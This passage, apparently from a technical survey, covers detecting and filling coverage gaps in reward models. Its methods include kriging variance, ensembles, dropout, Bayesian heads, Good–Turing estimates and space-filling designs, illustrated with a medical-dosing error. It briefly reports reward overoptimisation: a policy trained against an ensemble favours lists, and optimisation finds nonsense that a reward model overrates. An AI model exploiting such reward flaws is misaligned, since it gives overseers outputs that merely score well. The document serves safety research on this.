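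Estimating the kernel's parameters does not guarantee accurate error bars either. In a second example, Sacks and colleagues simulated burning methane, with seven rate constants and 79 runs, and estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood. The variance formula implied an average squared error of roughly 5 to 8 hundred-thousandths, but the actual error at 200 randomly chosen settings was 15 hundred-thousandths, two to three times as much. They considered this the correct order of magnitude, which may be good enough for ranking regions but not for deciding whether a particular reward is safe to use.

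*Designs for Computer Experiments that Minimize the Weighted Integrated Mean Square Prediction* (Leatherman, Dean and Santner, 2014) averages the expected error over a range of plausible correlation parameters instead of relying on one estimate. In the three-unit gap, giving length scales of 1 and 2 equal weight produces an average variance of 0.47, compared with 0.79 for a length scale of 1 alone and 0.14 for 2 alone. With averaging, a gap shows up unless every plausible length scale is long enough to bridge it, though the result still depends on the range someone chooses.

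A non-stationary kernel lets the length scale differ from place to place. If rewards for dosing answers change three times as quickly as rewards elsewhere, data points that were one length scale apart are now three apart, and the variance between them rises from 0.03 to 0.79. Christen and Sansó discuss models that divide the input space into regions, for which the variance may depend on the observed values. Because this removes the advantage of planning ahead, they suggest keeping a simple Gaussian process alongside for choosing new points. But a model needs labels in a region to learn that rewards change quickly there. With hardly any labels, the length scale has to come from the prior or from neighbouring regions, which is the same assumption that caused the problem.

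Cross-validation checks the predictions directly by removing one observation, predicting it from the rest and dividing the error by the predicted standard deviation. In the two-point example, if both rewards are 1, predicting one from the other gives an error of 0.5 standard deviations. If they are 1 and −1, the error is 2.0. The variance midway between the points is 0.03 in both cases, so only the residual reflects the change in rewards.

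With comparisons, a single residual means little, because if the reward model correctly gives one response a 75% chance of being preferred, labellers should still choose the other a quarter of the time. A team needs about a dozen held-out labels from a region to tell whether the reward model agrees with labellers 50% or 75% of the time there, and even then the difference is only two standard errors. Residuals can therefore reveal a wrong smoothness assumption where labels exist, while kriging variance can identify regions with too few labels to compute residuals. Neither measure would detect the misplaced decimal point if every nearby label happened to involve only correct doses.

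## Detecting gaps in neural reward models

A gap detector gives each output, or each pair of outputs, a score that should be high where the comparisons do not determine the reward. Kriging variance provides such a score for a kernel chosen in advance. A neural reward model learns its own embedding, so developers use detectors based on that embedding, on disagreement between several versions of the model, or on named categories of data.

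| Detector | What it takes in | What it computes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads or adapters | Several reward models, usually built on one language model | How much their rewards differ | Errors that all the members share |
| Dropout | One reward model, run many times with random parts switched off | How much the reward varies between runs | Features to which the model gives no weight |
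| Bayesian linear head | The embeddings of all compared pairs | How poorly the comparisons determine the weights an output depends on | Differences that the embedding leaves out |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | The embeddings of all labelled outputs | The distance to the closest one | Weak links between groups, and differences that the embedding leaves out |
| Good–Turing estimate | A category for each comparison | The share of the sampled distribution in unseen categories | Which categories are missing |
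| Counts over named categories | Several attributes for each comparison | Combinations with too few comparisons | Anything that nobody thought to name |

### Ensembles, dropout and the Bayesian linear head

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting weights. Developers use the standard deviation of the models' rewards as an estimate of uncertainty. Training a large language model many times takes a lot of compute, so most teams share one model and train several heads, small networks that each turn the same embedding into a reward. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a middle option that keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains a small set of extra weights for each ensemble member.

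Linear heads show why ensemble members disagree in a gap. Training pulls the members' weights together in the directions the comparisons cover, but leaves each member's random starting weight unchanged in the other directions. How much the members disagree in a gap therefore depends on how widely the developers spread the starting weights.

The zero point of a reward is arbitrary, which complicates measuring disagreement within an ensemble. Suppose one member scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 6 and 5. They agree about the difference between the answers, but the sample standard deviation of their scores for each answer is 3.5. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the rewards for each pair of answers towards zero, so that all members use roughly the same scale.

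Dropout needs only one model. On each of several runs, it sets a random selection of the embedding's entries to zero and scales up the rest to keep the average reward the same. For a linear head with weights wᵢ, embedding entries zᵢ and a dropout rate q, the variance of the reward is

q / (1 − q) × Σ wᵢ²zᵢ²

This formula does not include the number of comparisons. If an output differs from the labelled ones only in an entry with weight zero, dropout adds no uncertainty for that output, even if the weight is zero only because no comparison tested that entry. Dropout is more complicated in a real network, but Eisenstein and colleagues also list it among the methods that do not account for distance from the data.

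The Bayesian linear head computes its uncertainty directly from the compared pairs:

uncertainty = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = λI + Σ δᵢδᵢᵀ

This is the square root of the earlier variance formula for a linear reward head, applied to a single output with embedding z, with λ replacing 1/τ² as the strength of the prior. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of detectors, uses this version, which leaves out the information factor p(1 − p). Omitting the factor makes H easy to update as labels arrive, but it treats every comparison as at least four times as informative as it is.

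The formula can also raise false alarms because it gives the uncertainty of a single reward. Suppose λ = 1 and each answer's embedding has two entries, the second of which is 1 for Welsh answers and 0 for English ones. Labellers have made 100 comparisons, all between English answers whose first entries differ by 1. Two Welsh answers with embeddings (1, 1) and (0, 1) each have an uncertainty of about 1.0, because the second entry never differed in a comparison. But that entry cancels when the two Welsh answers are compared, so the uncertainty of the difference between their rewards is only 0.10. A detector that scores outputs one at a time would flag both answers, although under the linear model the comparisons determine their order well.

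### Four detectors on the same test

*RewardUQ* compared four detectors: 20 heads on a fixed embedding, eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and the Bayesian linear head. The dropout version used the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO. The researchers trained each detector on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (about 77,000), and the Tulu 3 mixture (about 273,000).

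They also varied the starting model. Some runs began from Qwen 3 general language models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Others began from Skywork-Reward-V2, versions of Qwen 3 with up to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Because of the cost, the researchers tried LoRA and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They tested everything on RewardBench.

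Each detector gives a reward interval, the predicted reward plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two outputs do not overlap. The researchers then ranked the detectors by this score:

score = CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

Here a is the accuracy, CT is the share of all test comparisons that the model gets right with confidence, and CF is the share it gets wrong with confidence.

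The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The two methods that rely on a fixed embedding did much better when they started from a Skywork model. When they started from Qwen 3, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which also adapt the language model itself.

Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. As size increased, the share of confident mistakes fell more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose. But the researchers also describe the smaller models as slightly overconfident when they make confident predictions, so the effect of size on overconfidence is not entirely clear.

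The score also mixes accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Suppose a reward model is right 80% of the time, and its detector labels half of the correct predictions but only a fifth of the mistakes as confident. The score is 0.37, but it would rise to 0.40 if the detector reported zero uncertainty for every output. The ranking excluded poorly calibrated settings, which limits this problem without removing it. The Skywork starting models also had higher accuracy, so part of their lead may come from better predictions rather than better detection of gaps.

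When training starts from a tuned model, the Bayesian linear head's matrix H contains only the comparisons from the final stage, not the 26 million that shaped the embedding. The head can therefore assign high uncertainty to a region that the earlier training covered well.

### Why good average calibration can hide a gap

*RewardUQ* found that the detectors were reasonably well calibrated. The calibration measure groups test comparisons by the predicted probability that labellers prefer a given output, then compares each group's average prediction with how often labellers chose that output. The average difference was typically below 10 percentage points.

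A gap can easily disappear in such an average. Suppose 20% of test comparisons have a predicted probability of 90%. The prediction is accurate for most of these, but a twentieth of them, or 1% of the whole test, come from a gap where the true probability is 50%. The actual rate for the group is then 88%, which adds only 0.4 percentage points to the calibration error. The measure for the intervals is even less sensitive. If the lower bound for this group is 80%, the error is zero, because 88% is above the bound.

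Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether uncertainty predicts error on individual comparisons. They trained a reward model on all the human labels for pairs of summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels sampled from those predictions. Since they knew the exact preference probability for every pair, they could measure the ensembles' error without label noise.

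In Gleave and Irving's earlier tests on human labels, the predictions were well calibrated, but the ensemble's disagreement was only weakly correlated with its error. The rank correlation rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. They conclude that the uncertainty estimates were poor.

A low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because uncertainty describes the typical size of an error, and any single error may be close to zero by chance. If errors are normally distributed and the true uncertainty typically varies by a factor of 1.6 in either direction, even a perfect detector would reach a correlation of only about 0.4. The ensembles also learned only one task, summarising Reddit posts, which may have contained few large gaps. Comparing the average error of groups with high and low uncertainty would be more informative, because averaging reduces the chance variation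 in individual errors.

### Errors that every member shares

Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. For example, if each member's error had a shared part with a standard deviation of 1 and a separate part with a standard deviation of 0.3, the members would disagree by about 0.3, however many there were. Averaging five of them would reduce the typical error only from 1.04 to 1.01.

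*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction for training against an ensemble. If the members' errors are independent and unbiased, the loss from optimising the wrong reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members. Adding members does not remove errors that come from a common base model.

To test how much the base model matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models at a given size had similar accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. But when one of them selected the best of n outputs, reward models from other pretraining runs scored the selected outputs lower than reward models from the same run did. Reward models with the same pretraining therefore tended to overrate the same outputs.

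In a summarisation test at the largest model size, a bigger reward model judged the selected outputs. Outputs selected by ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs beat the unoptimised model's outputs 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles from one pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models.

Even pretraining the ensemble's reward models separately did not remove every mistake they shared. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers did. Lists were not especially rare in the data, so this may not be a coverage gap. But it shows that all the models in an ensemble can give high scores to the same quirk, in which case disagreement between them gives no warning.

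Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how quickly shared training reduces disagreement. They trained small language models from a common checkpoint, with the remaining data in different orders, and compared them with fully independent runs. The results approximately followed

share of disagreement lost = 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

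Models that share half of their training disagree about 63% less than independent models, and extrapolating to 90% shared training gives a reduction of about 82%. LoRA adapters trained from a late checkpoint disagreed only a quarter to half as much as fully trained copies from the same checkpoint. According to the formula, the adapters therefore keep only about 8% to 15% of the disagreement between independent models. These models predicted text, so the exact figures may not apply to rewards, but reward model ensembles usually share all of their pretraining.

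Sharing most of the network also causes problems in robotics. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined an ensemble of five models that predict a robot's movements and share 89% of their parameters. Replacing them with five separate models halved the ratio of error to disagreement, although the test had only four independent trajectories. Varying the heads may also help. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that five heads with different settings worked better than 15 with the same settings.

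Disagreement between models can even fall when their errors rise. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three models on top of one fixed image encoder to predict how a block moves when a robot pushes it. When they made the floor slippery, the models' position error rose to 2.8 times its normal level, but their disagreement fell by about a quarter. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

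The image features contained information about the slippery floor, but none of the three models used information about how the block had responded to earlier pushes, so they had no basis for disagreeing about it. Reward heads could fail in the same way if none of them used the position of a decimal point in a dose. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that greater diversity among ensemble members would solve the problem.

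### When the embedding hides the gap

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids errors shared between heads, because it measures how far an output's embedding is from those of labelled outputs and doesn't use predicted rewards. But it doesn't reflect which outputs labellers compared. In the earlier example of three short and three long answers, every answer had labels, so its distance to the data was zero even though comparisons linked the two groups only weakly.

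The usefulness of the distance also depends on the quality of the embedding. In feature collapse, a network maps different inputs to the same or nearly the same vector. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a Gaussian process using a learned embedding has low uncertainty about an unfamiliar input if the network maps that input to the same region as the training data.

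Suppose labellers have thoroughly covered an answer with the correct drug dose, and an answer with a misplaced decimal point lies 0.05 length scales away in the embedding. With a squared exponential kernel of unit variance, the standard deviation at the wrong answer is √(1 − e^(−0.0025)), or 0.05. The reward model gives both answers nearly the same reward, and the Bayesian linear head gives them almost the same uncertainty. The wrong answer is also very close to the nearest label, so this kind of error looks well covered even though nobody has labelled it.

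Missing comparisons can also cause the collapse that hides them. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that networks trained to predict labels can discard much of their input. If no comparison depends on a decimal point, nothing in the reward model's loss keeps its representations of the two doses apart. Pretraining may have already separated them, but further training of the whole network can undo that separation.

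Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work out how much a reward model loses when its embedding merges outputs. Their example has three outputs with two features each: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). People prefer the first output to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each by two to one, as in the earlier example with A, B and C. An embedding that keeps only the first feature merges the first and third outputs. The reward model then predicts that people will choose the first over the third 50% of the time, but the true figure is 33%. An embedding with both features separates all three outputs, but the cycle remains.

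In general, they split the loss above the best achievable level into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from averaging preferences over outputs with the same embedding. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single reward function can match. In the three-output example, their total is 0.057 per pair of different outputs, whether the embedding has one feature or two. The total is all embedding loss with one feature and all agreement cost with two.

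Unlimited labels would not remove the embedding loss, and a detector that uses only the same embedding cannot find it, but the agreement cost appears in the data as inconsistent preferences. In experiments with simulated preferences, joke ratings, and sushi rankings, Dong and colleagues found that larger embeddings reduced the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate size, so a richer embedding can make gaps easier to detect without making the reward model more accurate. Their embedding loss counts only outputs with identical embeddings, but nearly identical embeddings are probably the more common problem in large networks.

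Some training methods are meant to prevent collapse. One is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which keeps distances in the embedding within fixed multiples of distances between the inputs. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that this constraint reduced collapse in image classifiers, while training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent it. But a misplaced decimal point is a small change in the text, so the constraint might not separate the two doses by much.

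Developers can also check for collapse directly. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) compares how densely training data surround familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the embedding. If the two ranges of density do not overlap, none of the unfamiliar inputs tested has collapsed onto familiar ones. For the medical assistant, a team could change the dose in each answer by a factor of ten and measure how far the embedding moves. If merely rephrasing the answer moves it farther, distance in that embedding is a poor guide to dosing errors.

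### Methods that need no reward model

If each comparison has a category, such as a topic and a language, a team can look for gaps without using a reward model at all. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of categories that appear exactly once:

estimated share in unseen categories = categories seen exactly once / number of comparisons

For example, if 1,200 categories appear exactly once among 60,000 comparisons, about 2% of the sampled distribution lies in categories that do not appear. Removing a single comparison eliminates its category from the data only if that category appeared once, so the share of such comparisons estimates how often a new comparison would bring a new category. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

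The estimate is quite precise for a sample this large. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its mean squared error is at most 0.617/n, so the typical error for 60,000 comparisons is at most about 0.3 percentage points. The estimate is also accurate in the earlier example of 1,000 kinds of prompt that each make up 1 in 100,000. On average, 549 of them have no label and 329 have exactly one. The estimate is therefore 329/60,000, or 0.55%, which matches the true share of the 549 missing kinds.

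If the share in unseen categories is very small, however, the estimation error can be large relative to that share. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error without assumptions about the distribution.

Good–Turing assumes that the comparisons are a random sample from the distribution of interest. If a team took its prompts from a collection of safety tests, the 2% applies to new prompts from that collection, not to prompts from users. A random sample of real user prompts allows a more direct check. If 100 of 5,000 such prompts fall in categories with no comparisons, the estimated share is 2% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, regardless of how the team chose its training prompts.

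The estimate also depends on how fine the categories are. It is 100% if every prompt is its own category, and likely to be zero if there are only a few broad topics. A category with a single comparison counts as seen, although one label is rarely enough to determine its rewards.

Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, replaces categories with distances. The share of data points with no other data point within distance r estimates the probability that a new point will lie farther than r from all of them. The typical error is at most √(7/n), or about 1.1 percentage points for 60,000 independent points. The two outputs in a comparison are not independent, because they answer the same prompt and may be close together. Including both could make an isolated prompt seem to have a neighbour, so a team should use only one. The distances still need some embedding, so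 feature collapse can affect this version too.

Good–Turing estimates how much is missing, and Asudeh and colleagues' search for uncovered combinations identifies what is missing. Suppose each comparison has one of 24 languages, 50 topics and ten types of user, which makes 12,000 full combinations. If a combination needs 30 comparisons to count as covered, 60,000 comparisons can cover at most 2,000 combinations. A list of the remaining 10,000 or more would be too long to use.

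Their search therefore includes broader patterns that specify only some attributes, such as Welsh dosing questions from any type of user. It reports a pattern only if that pattern has too few comparisons and every pattern one step broader has enough. If Welsh as a whole has too few, the search reports Welsh and skips the 560 narrower patterns within it. If Welsh and dosing each have enough but their combination does not, the search reports the combination.

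The number of reported patterns can still grow exponentially with the number of attributes, and an expert has to discard combinations that rarely occur, such as teenagers with graduate degrees. But the counts do not depend on the embedding, so they can reveal a shortage of Welsh dosing questions even if the network embeds them close to English ones.

The attributes can describe the prompt and both outputs in a pair. In the example with short and long answers, counting pairs by length would show 600 comparisons within the two groups and only four between them.

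### Testing a detector

For any detector to pass, the reward model must make more errors in the regions the detector flags than elsewhere. To test this, a team would draw new prompts and pairs of outputs at random from real use, then flag the 5% of pairs with the highest uncertainty or, for a count-based method, the pairs in uncovered categories. Labellers would then judge 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged pairs without knowing which were which. The labels need to be new because training has already fitted the reward model to the old ones.

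If the reward model agrees with labellers on 75% of unflagged pairs and 65% of flagged pairs, the difference is about five standard errors. With 200 pairs in each group, the same difference would be only about two standard errors.

The team also has to check whether the flagged pairs are simply hard to judge. *RewardUQ*'s division into confident and unconfident predictions does not settle this, since two intervals can overlap just because the rewards are close. A reward model would make more mistakes on such pairs even without a detector. A fair test compares flagged and unflagged pairs with similar predicted probabilities. Suppose the reward model predicts a 75% chance for its preferred output in both groups. If labellers choose that output 75% of the time in unflagged pairs but only 60% in flagged ones, the detector has found errors that the predicted probabilities did not reveal. If several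 people label each pair, the team can also see whether they disagree more with one another in the flagged group.

A detector can do well on this test and still miss gaps. If it fails to flag a gap that makes up 1% of use, only about ten of the 1,000 unflagged pairs will come from that gap, too few to noticeably change the average. The team can check for this by running the detector in the earlier experiment that withholds dosing labels. If errors on dosing answers rise sharply but the detector does not flag those answers, it would probably also miss similar gaps that were not created on purpose.

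## Space-filling designs for spreading comparisons

A team that knows where comparisons are missing still has to decide which new ones to label. A space-filling design is a set of points spread out so that no part of a region is far from a point. Statisticians use such designs to choose inputs for slow computer simulations before running any of them. For a reward model, the points would be embeddings of outputs or of pairs of outputs, and labelling would replace running the simulation.

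### Minimax and maximin distance

Johnson, Moore and Ylvisaker proposed two ways to spread points in their 1990 paper *Minimax and maximin distance designs*. A minimax design minimizes the fill distance, which is the largest distance from any point in the space to its nearest data point. A maximin design maximizes the spacing, which is the distance between its two closest points. Pronzato and Müller (2012), in *Design of computer experiments*, compare the two to ways of arranging tables in a restaurant. A maximin arrangement keeps the tables far apart so that guests don't overhear each other, while a minimax arrangement keeps a waiter close to a table wherever he stands.

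With five points on a line from 0 to 1, the designs are:

| Design | Points | Spacing | Fill distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Minimax | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The maximin design uses both ends of the line, because a point at the edge has a neighbour on only one side. Spacing is much easier to compute than fill distance, which requires searching the whole region. Pronzato (2017), in *Minimax and maximin space-filling designs*, proves that a maximin design with as few closest pairs as possible has a fill distance no larger than its spacing. He gives this result as the reason people often settle for maximin.

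Neither criterion needs a model of the reward, but the 1990 paper connected both to kriging. If rewards are only weakly correlated even between neighbouring points, the kriging variance at a point depends almost entirely on its nearest data point. A minimax design then minimizes the largest variance. A maximin design makes the observed rewards as close to independent as possible, so that each adds the most new information.

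*Minimax and minimax projection designs using clustering* (2016) credits the 1990 paper with showing that minimax designs minimise the worst-case prediction error, but Pronzato and Müller point out that the result holds only as the correlation becomes very weak. Neither design predicts much in that case. If the correlation at distance t is e^(−40t), which is 0.02 at a distance of 0.1, the largest kriging variance for five points on a line is 0.9997 with the minimax design and 0.9999 with the maximin design, where 1 means the data have removed no uncertainty. With a stronger correlation of e^(−7t), the largest variances are 0.75 and 0.70, so the maximin design is better even in the worst case. The minimax design does worse here because the ends of the line have data on only one side.

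### Latin hypercubes and maximum projection designs

Suppose a team spreads 16 questions about drug doses over a four-by-four grid of patient age and dose size. If the reward turns out to depend only on age, the 16 labels cover just four ages.

A Latin hypercube avoids this. The team divides the range of each attribute into 16 equal intervals and chooses questions so that every interval of age and every interval of dose contains exactly one question. It builds the design by putting each attribute's intervals in random order and pairing the two lists. A version with four questions might use the interval pairs (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 1) and (4, 3).

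The random order can also produce (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), which leaves two corners of the square empty. This is rare with more points. The textbook chapter *Space-filling Design* generated about 4.5 million ten-point Latin hypercubes before one roughly lined up along the diagonal. But Deng, Kang and Lin (2025), in *Design of Experiments for Emulations*, warn that random Latin hypercubes often fill the space poorly, with points clustering along diagonals. A common remedy is to search for the Latin hypercube with the largest spacing between points.

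A Latin hypercube guarantees good spread in each attribute alone, but not in combinations of two or more. Joseph, Gul and Ba (2015), in *Maximum projection designs for computer experiments*, wanted points to stay apart whichever attributes turn out to matter. They give each pair of points a cost and choose the design with the lowest average:

cost of a pair = 1 / product of the squared differences in each attribute

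If two points differ by 0.5 in both of two attributes, the penalty is 16. If they differ by 0.7 in one and 0.1 in the other, the distance between them is the same, but the penalty is 204, because they nearly coincide if only the second attribute matters. Joseph and colleagues derive this penalty by averaging over all the ways of dividing importance among the attributes.

In a comparison of several designs with 100 points in ten dimensions, the maximin Latin hypercube was among the designs with the largest spacing when all ten dimensions were counted, but maximum projection designs had larger spacing once even one dimension was dropped. No design was clearly best on fill distance.

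These designs suit named attributes, such as age and dose, better than the entries of an embedding, because the criterion they minimize depends on the axes and an embedding has no natural axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves all distances unchanged, but two points that differed by 0.5 on each of two axes can then differ by 0.71 on one and 0 on the other, which makes the criterion infinite.

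### When spreading improves predictions

Spreading points out works well if the team already knows how quickly the reward changes. If the team has to learn this from the same labels, it also needs some points close together.

Pronzato and Müller demonstrate this with seven points in a square. They start from the best seven-point Latin hypercube for both spacing and fill distance, then move its central point halfway to a corner. This doubles the information about the correlation parameter. The largest prediction variance, including an allowance for not knowing the correlation, falls from 1.91 to 1.51. They suggest starting with a spread design and replacing a few of its points with ones chosen to estimate the correlation, though the benefit fades as the number of points grows.

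*Distance-distributed design for Gaussian process surrogates* (2018) reports that points drawn uniformly at random were better, sometimes substantially, than maximin designs or Latin hypercubes for learning a kernel's parameters. Random points give a more useful mix of short and long distances.

For reward models, the drawback is most serious when a small edit changes the quality of an answer. Suppose a correct dose and the same dose with a misplaced decimal point have nearly the same embedding. A maximin design would not select both for labelling, although comparing them is the most direct way to learn that the reward changes sharply between them.

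### Choosing from a pool of candidates

A team cannot put a point anywhere it likes in an embedding, because it needs an actual output that lands there. It can instead collect a large pool of unlabelled outputs and choose among them with the farthest-point algorithm:

1. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest labelled output.
2. Choose the candidate for which this distance is largest.
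3. Treat that candidate as labelled, recompute the distances, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

Suppose the labels are at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 on a line, and the candidates are at 3, 5 and 7. Their distances to the nearest label are 1, 3 and 1, so the algorithm picks 5. The candidates at 3 and 7 are still 1 away from their nearest labels, so the largest candidate distance falls from 3 to 1. The largest distance anywhere between 0 and 10 falls only to 1.5, at 3.5 and 6.5, where the pool has no candidates. Recomputing the distances after each pick matters because the farthest candidates are often near-duplicates. If the candidates were at 4.9, 5 and 5.1, a team that chose all three from the original distances would label almost the same output three times.

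When the algorithm starts from a single point, its fill distance is at most twice the smallest possible for the same number of points. *Greedy algorithms for incremental design with guaranteed packing and covering performance* (Pronzato, 2025) traces this result to Gonzalez in 1985. To see why the bound holds, suppose that after k picks some point is still at least a distance r from all of them. That point and the k picks are then all at least r apart. In any other design with k points, two of these k + 1 points must share a nearest design point, which must be at least r/2 from one of them.

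The method is most promising for rare kinds of prompt. In the earlier example of 1,000 kinds that each make up 1 in 100,000 prompts, random sampling left about 549 kinds without a label. But unlabelled prompts are easy to collect, and a pool of a million would contain about ten of each kind. If the embedding placed each kind in its own cluster, far from everything else, the algorithm could reach every missing kind with about 549 more labels, far fewer than random sampling would need.

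### The limit set by dimension

Real embeddings rarely separate prompts so neatly, and spreading points evenly becomes impractical as dimensions increase. Cells with sides of 0.1 divide a unit square into 100 parts and a ten-dimensional unit cube into 10 billion. 60,000 labels would occupy at most 0.0006% of the ten-dimensional cells.

Choosing the farthest point is also less useful in high dimensions, because random points are nearly all about the same distance apart. Pronzato (2017) explains that the squared distance between two random points in a unit cube concentrates around one sixth of the number of dimensions. The distance averages 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.25 in two dimensions, compared with 26.1 and a standard deviation of only 0.24 in 4,096 dimensions. Pronzato concludes that minimax and maximin designs based on ordinary distance "do not seem relevant" in high dimensions,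 and considers only about ten dimensions or fewer.

In his 2025 slides, Pronzato recommends replacing the fill distance with an average distance in about ten or more dimensions. This changes where the points should go. For 1,024 points drawn uniformly in 30 dimensions, the average squared distance is smallest when they come from a central cube with sides 55% as long as the full cube's, which holds about 0.000002% of the volume. The farthest-point algorithm instead pushes points towards the boundary.

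### Does lower intrinsic dimension help?

These calculations assume that points fill the whole cube, but a language model's outputs may vary in far fewer directions than their embeddings have entries. The number of these directions is the outputs' intrinsic dimension. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed a classifier's last layer to a few numbers, which supports this idea.

A low intrinsic dimension would help, but perhaps not enough. In eight dimensions, 60,000 labels allow a grid with about four points along each side. In 16 dimensions, they are slightly too few to try every combination of high and low values.

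The evidence also comes from image classifiers, and sorting images into a few categories probably takes fewer directions than judging open-ended answers. Compression that preserves average accuracy could still discard the small variation that separates a correct dose from a dangerous one.

A team could estimate the intrinsic dimension of its outputs by checking how quickly nearest-neighbour distances shrink as the pool grows. If the pool grows tenfold, the typical distance should fall by about 44% in four dimensions, 25% in eight and 2% in 100. This would show how many directions the outputs vary in, but not how many of those affect the reward.

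### Outliers and density weighting

Even in a few dimensions, the farthest-point algorithm favours outliers. If a garbled output is added to the number line at 30, it is 20 away from the nearest label, so the algorithm picks it before the candidate at 5. If 1% of a pool of 100,000 outputs are garbled and no two are alike, they could use up a budget of 1,000 labels. Some garbled outputs may be worth labelling, since optimisation can find nonsense that a reward model overrates, but few teams would want to label nothing else.

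Pronzato's slides describe a relaxed version of the algorithm that accepts any point whose distance from the points already chosen is at least a fraction α of the largest such distance. The fill distance is then at most 2/α times the best possible. With α = 0.5, a team could choose the most realistic output among those at least half as far away as the farthest. This removes some outliers, but not the one at 30, because the candidate at 5 is less than half as far from the labels as that outlier is.

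Weighting by the use distribution deals with the problem more directly. The team reduces the average distance from outputs in use to their nearest labels, rather than the largest distance. If 100 outputs in a random sample of use lie at 5 and one lies at 30, a label at 5 reduces the total distance by 300, while a label at 30 reduces it by only 20. Averaging over a random sample of use applies the weights automatically. This method takes more computation, though, because the team has to check every possible choice against the whole sample.

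Another option is to cover dense areas first. In *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (2022), Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues fix a radius and repeatedly choose the image with the most uncovered images within that radius. In image classification with very few labels, this gave higher accuracy than farthest-point selection. The result depends on the radius, which must be small enough that images within it usually belong to the same class.

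For a reward model, covering dense areas first would leave a lone garbled output until near the end. In a pool of a million prompts, a kind of prompt that makes up 1 in 100,000 has about ten members, so it would be covered before the garbled output but after every larger uncovered cluster. If the budget ran out before then, the rare kind would remain uncovered. Weighting by frequency alone also doesn't account for how much harm an error would do, so a team that cares about rare but dangerous questions could multiply each prompt's weight by the estimated harm from a wrong answer, or reserve part of the budget for those questions.

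### Spreading prompts and pairs

A comparison involves a prompt and two outputs, so a team has to spread both the prompts and the outputs. Adding prompts does not help with a style of answer that never appears in any pair, and if the team compares many styles on only a few topics, the other topics remain unlabelled.

Spreading the outputs one at a time ignores which outputs labellers compared, so a team could instead treat each pair as one point that combines both embeddings. In the earlier example, if a short answer has the value 1 and a long one has the value 10, a pair of short answers lies at (1, 1) and a pair of long ones at (10, 10). A mixed pair at (1, 10) is 9 away from both, so the algorithm would choose it if no mixed pair had a label. The distance should ignore the order of the outputs, since (1, 10) and (10, 1) represent the same comparison.

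However, once a mixed pair has a single label, its distance drops to zero and the algorithm has no basis for choosing it again. This suits simulations, where repeating a run adds nothing. But human labels are noisy, so a team needs to set a minimum number of labels for each area as well as a distance.

The number of possible pairs is another difficulty, since eight outputs for each of 100,000 prompts give 2.8 million pairs. It is easier to choose the prompts first and then one or more pairs within each. Always taking the two outputs farthest apart would give large training updates, as Xie and colleagues' analysis implies, but the reward model would rarely be trained on two nearly identical solutions of which only one is correct. Some of the chosen pairs should therefore be close together.

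### Tests of coverage-based selection

*B-Pref*, a 2021 reinforcement learning benchmark by Lee, Smith and colleagues, included an early test of choosing preference queries by coverage. Simulated teachers compared short clips of simulated robots' behaviour. One method drew a batch of random pairs and used farthest-point selection to choose a well-spread subset. It did no better than choosing pairs at random and took longer. Choosing pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed worked better.

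This is evidence against relying on spread alone, but it does not settle whether spread helps fill gaps. *B-Pref* measured the robots' final task performance, which may hardly change if the reward is wrong in situations they seldom encounter. Clips of a simulated robot also vary in different ways than prompts and answers in language do.

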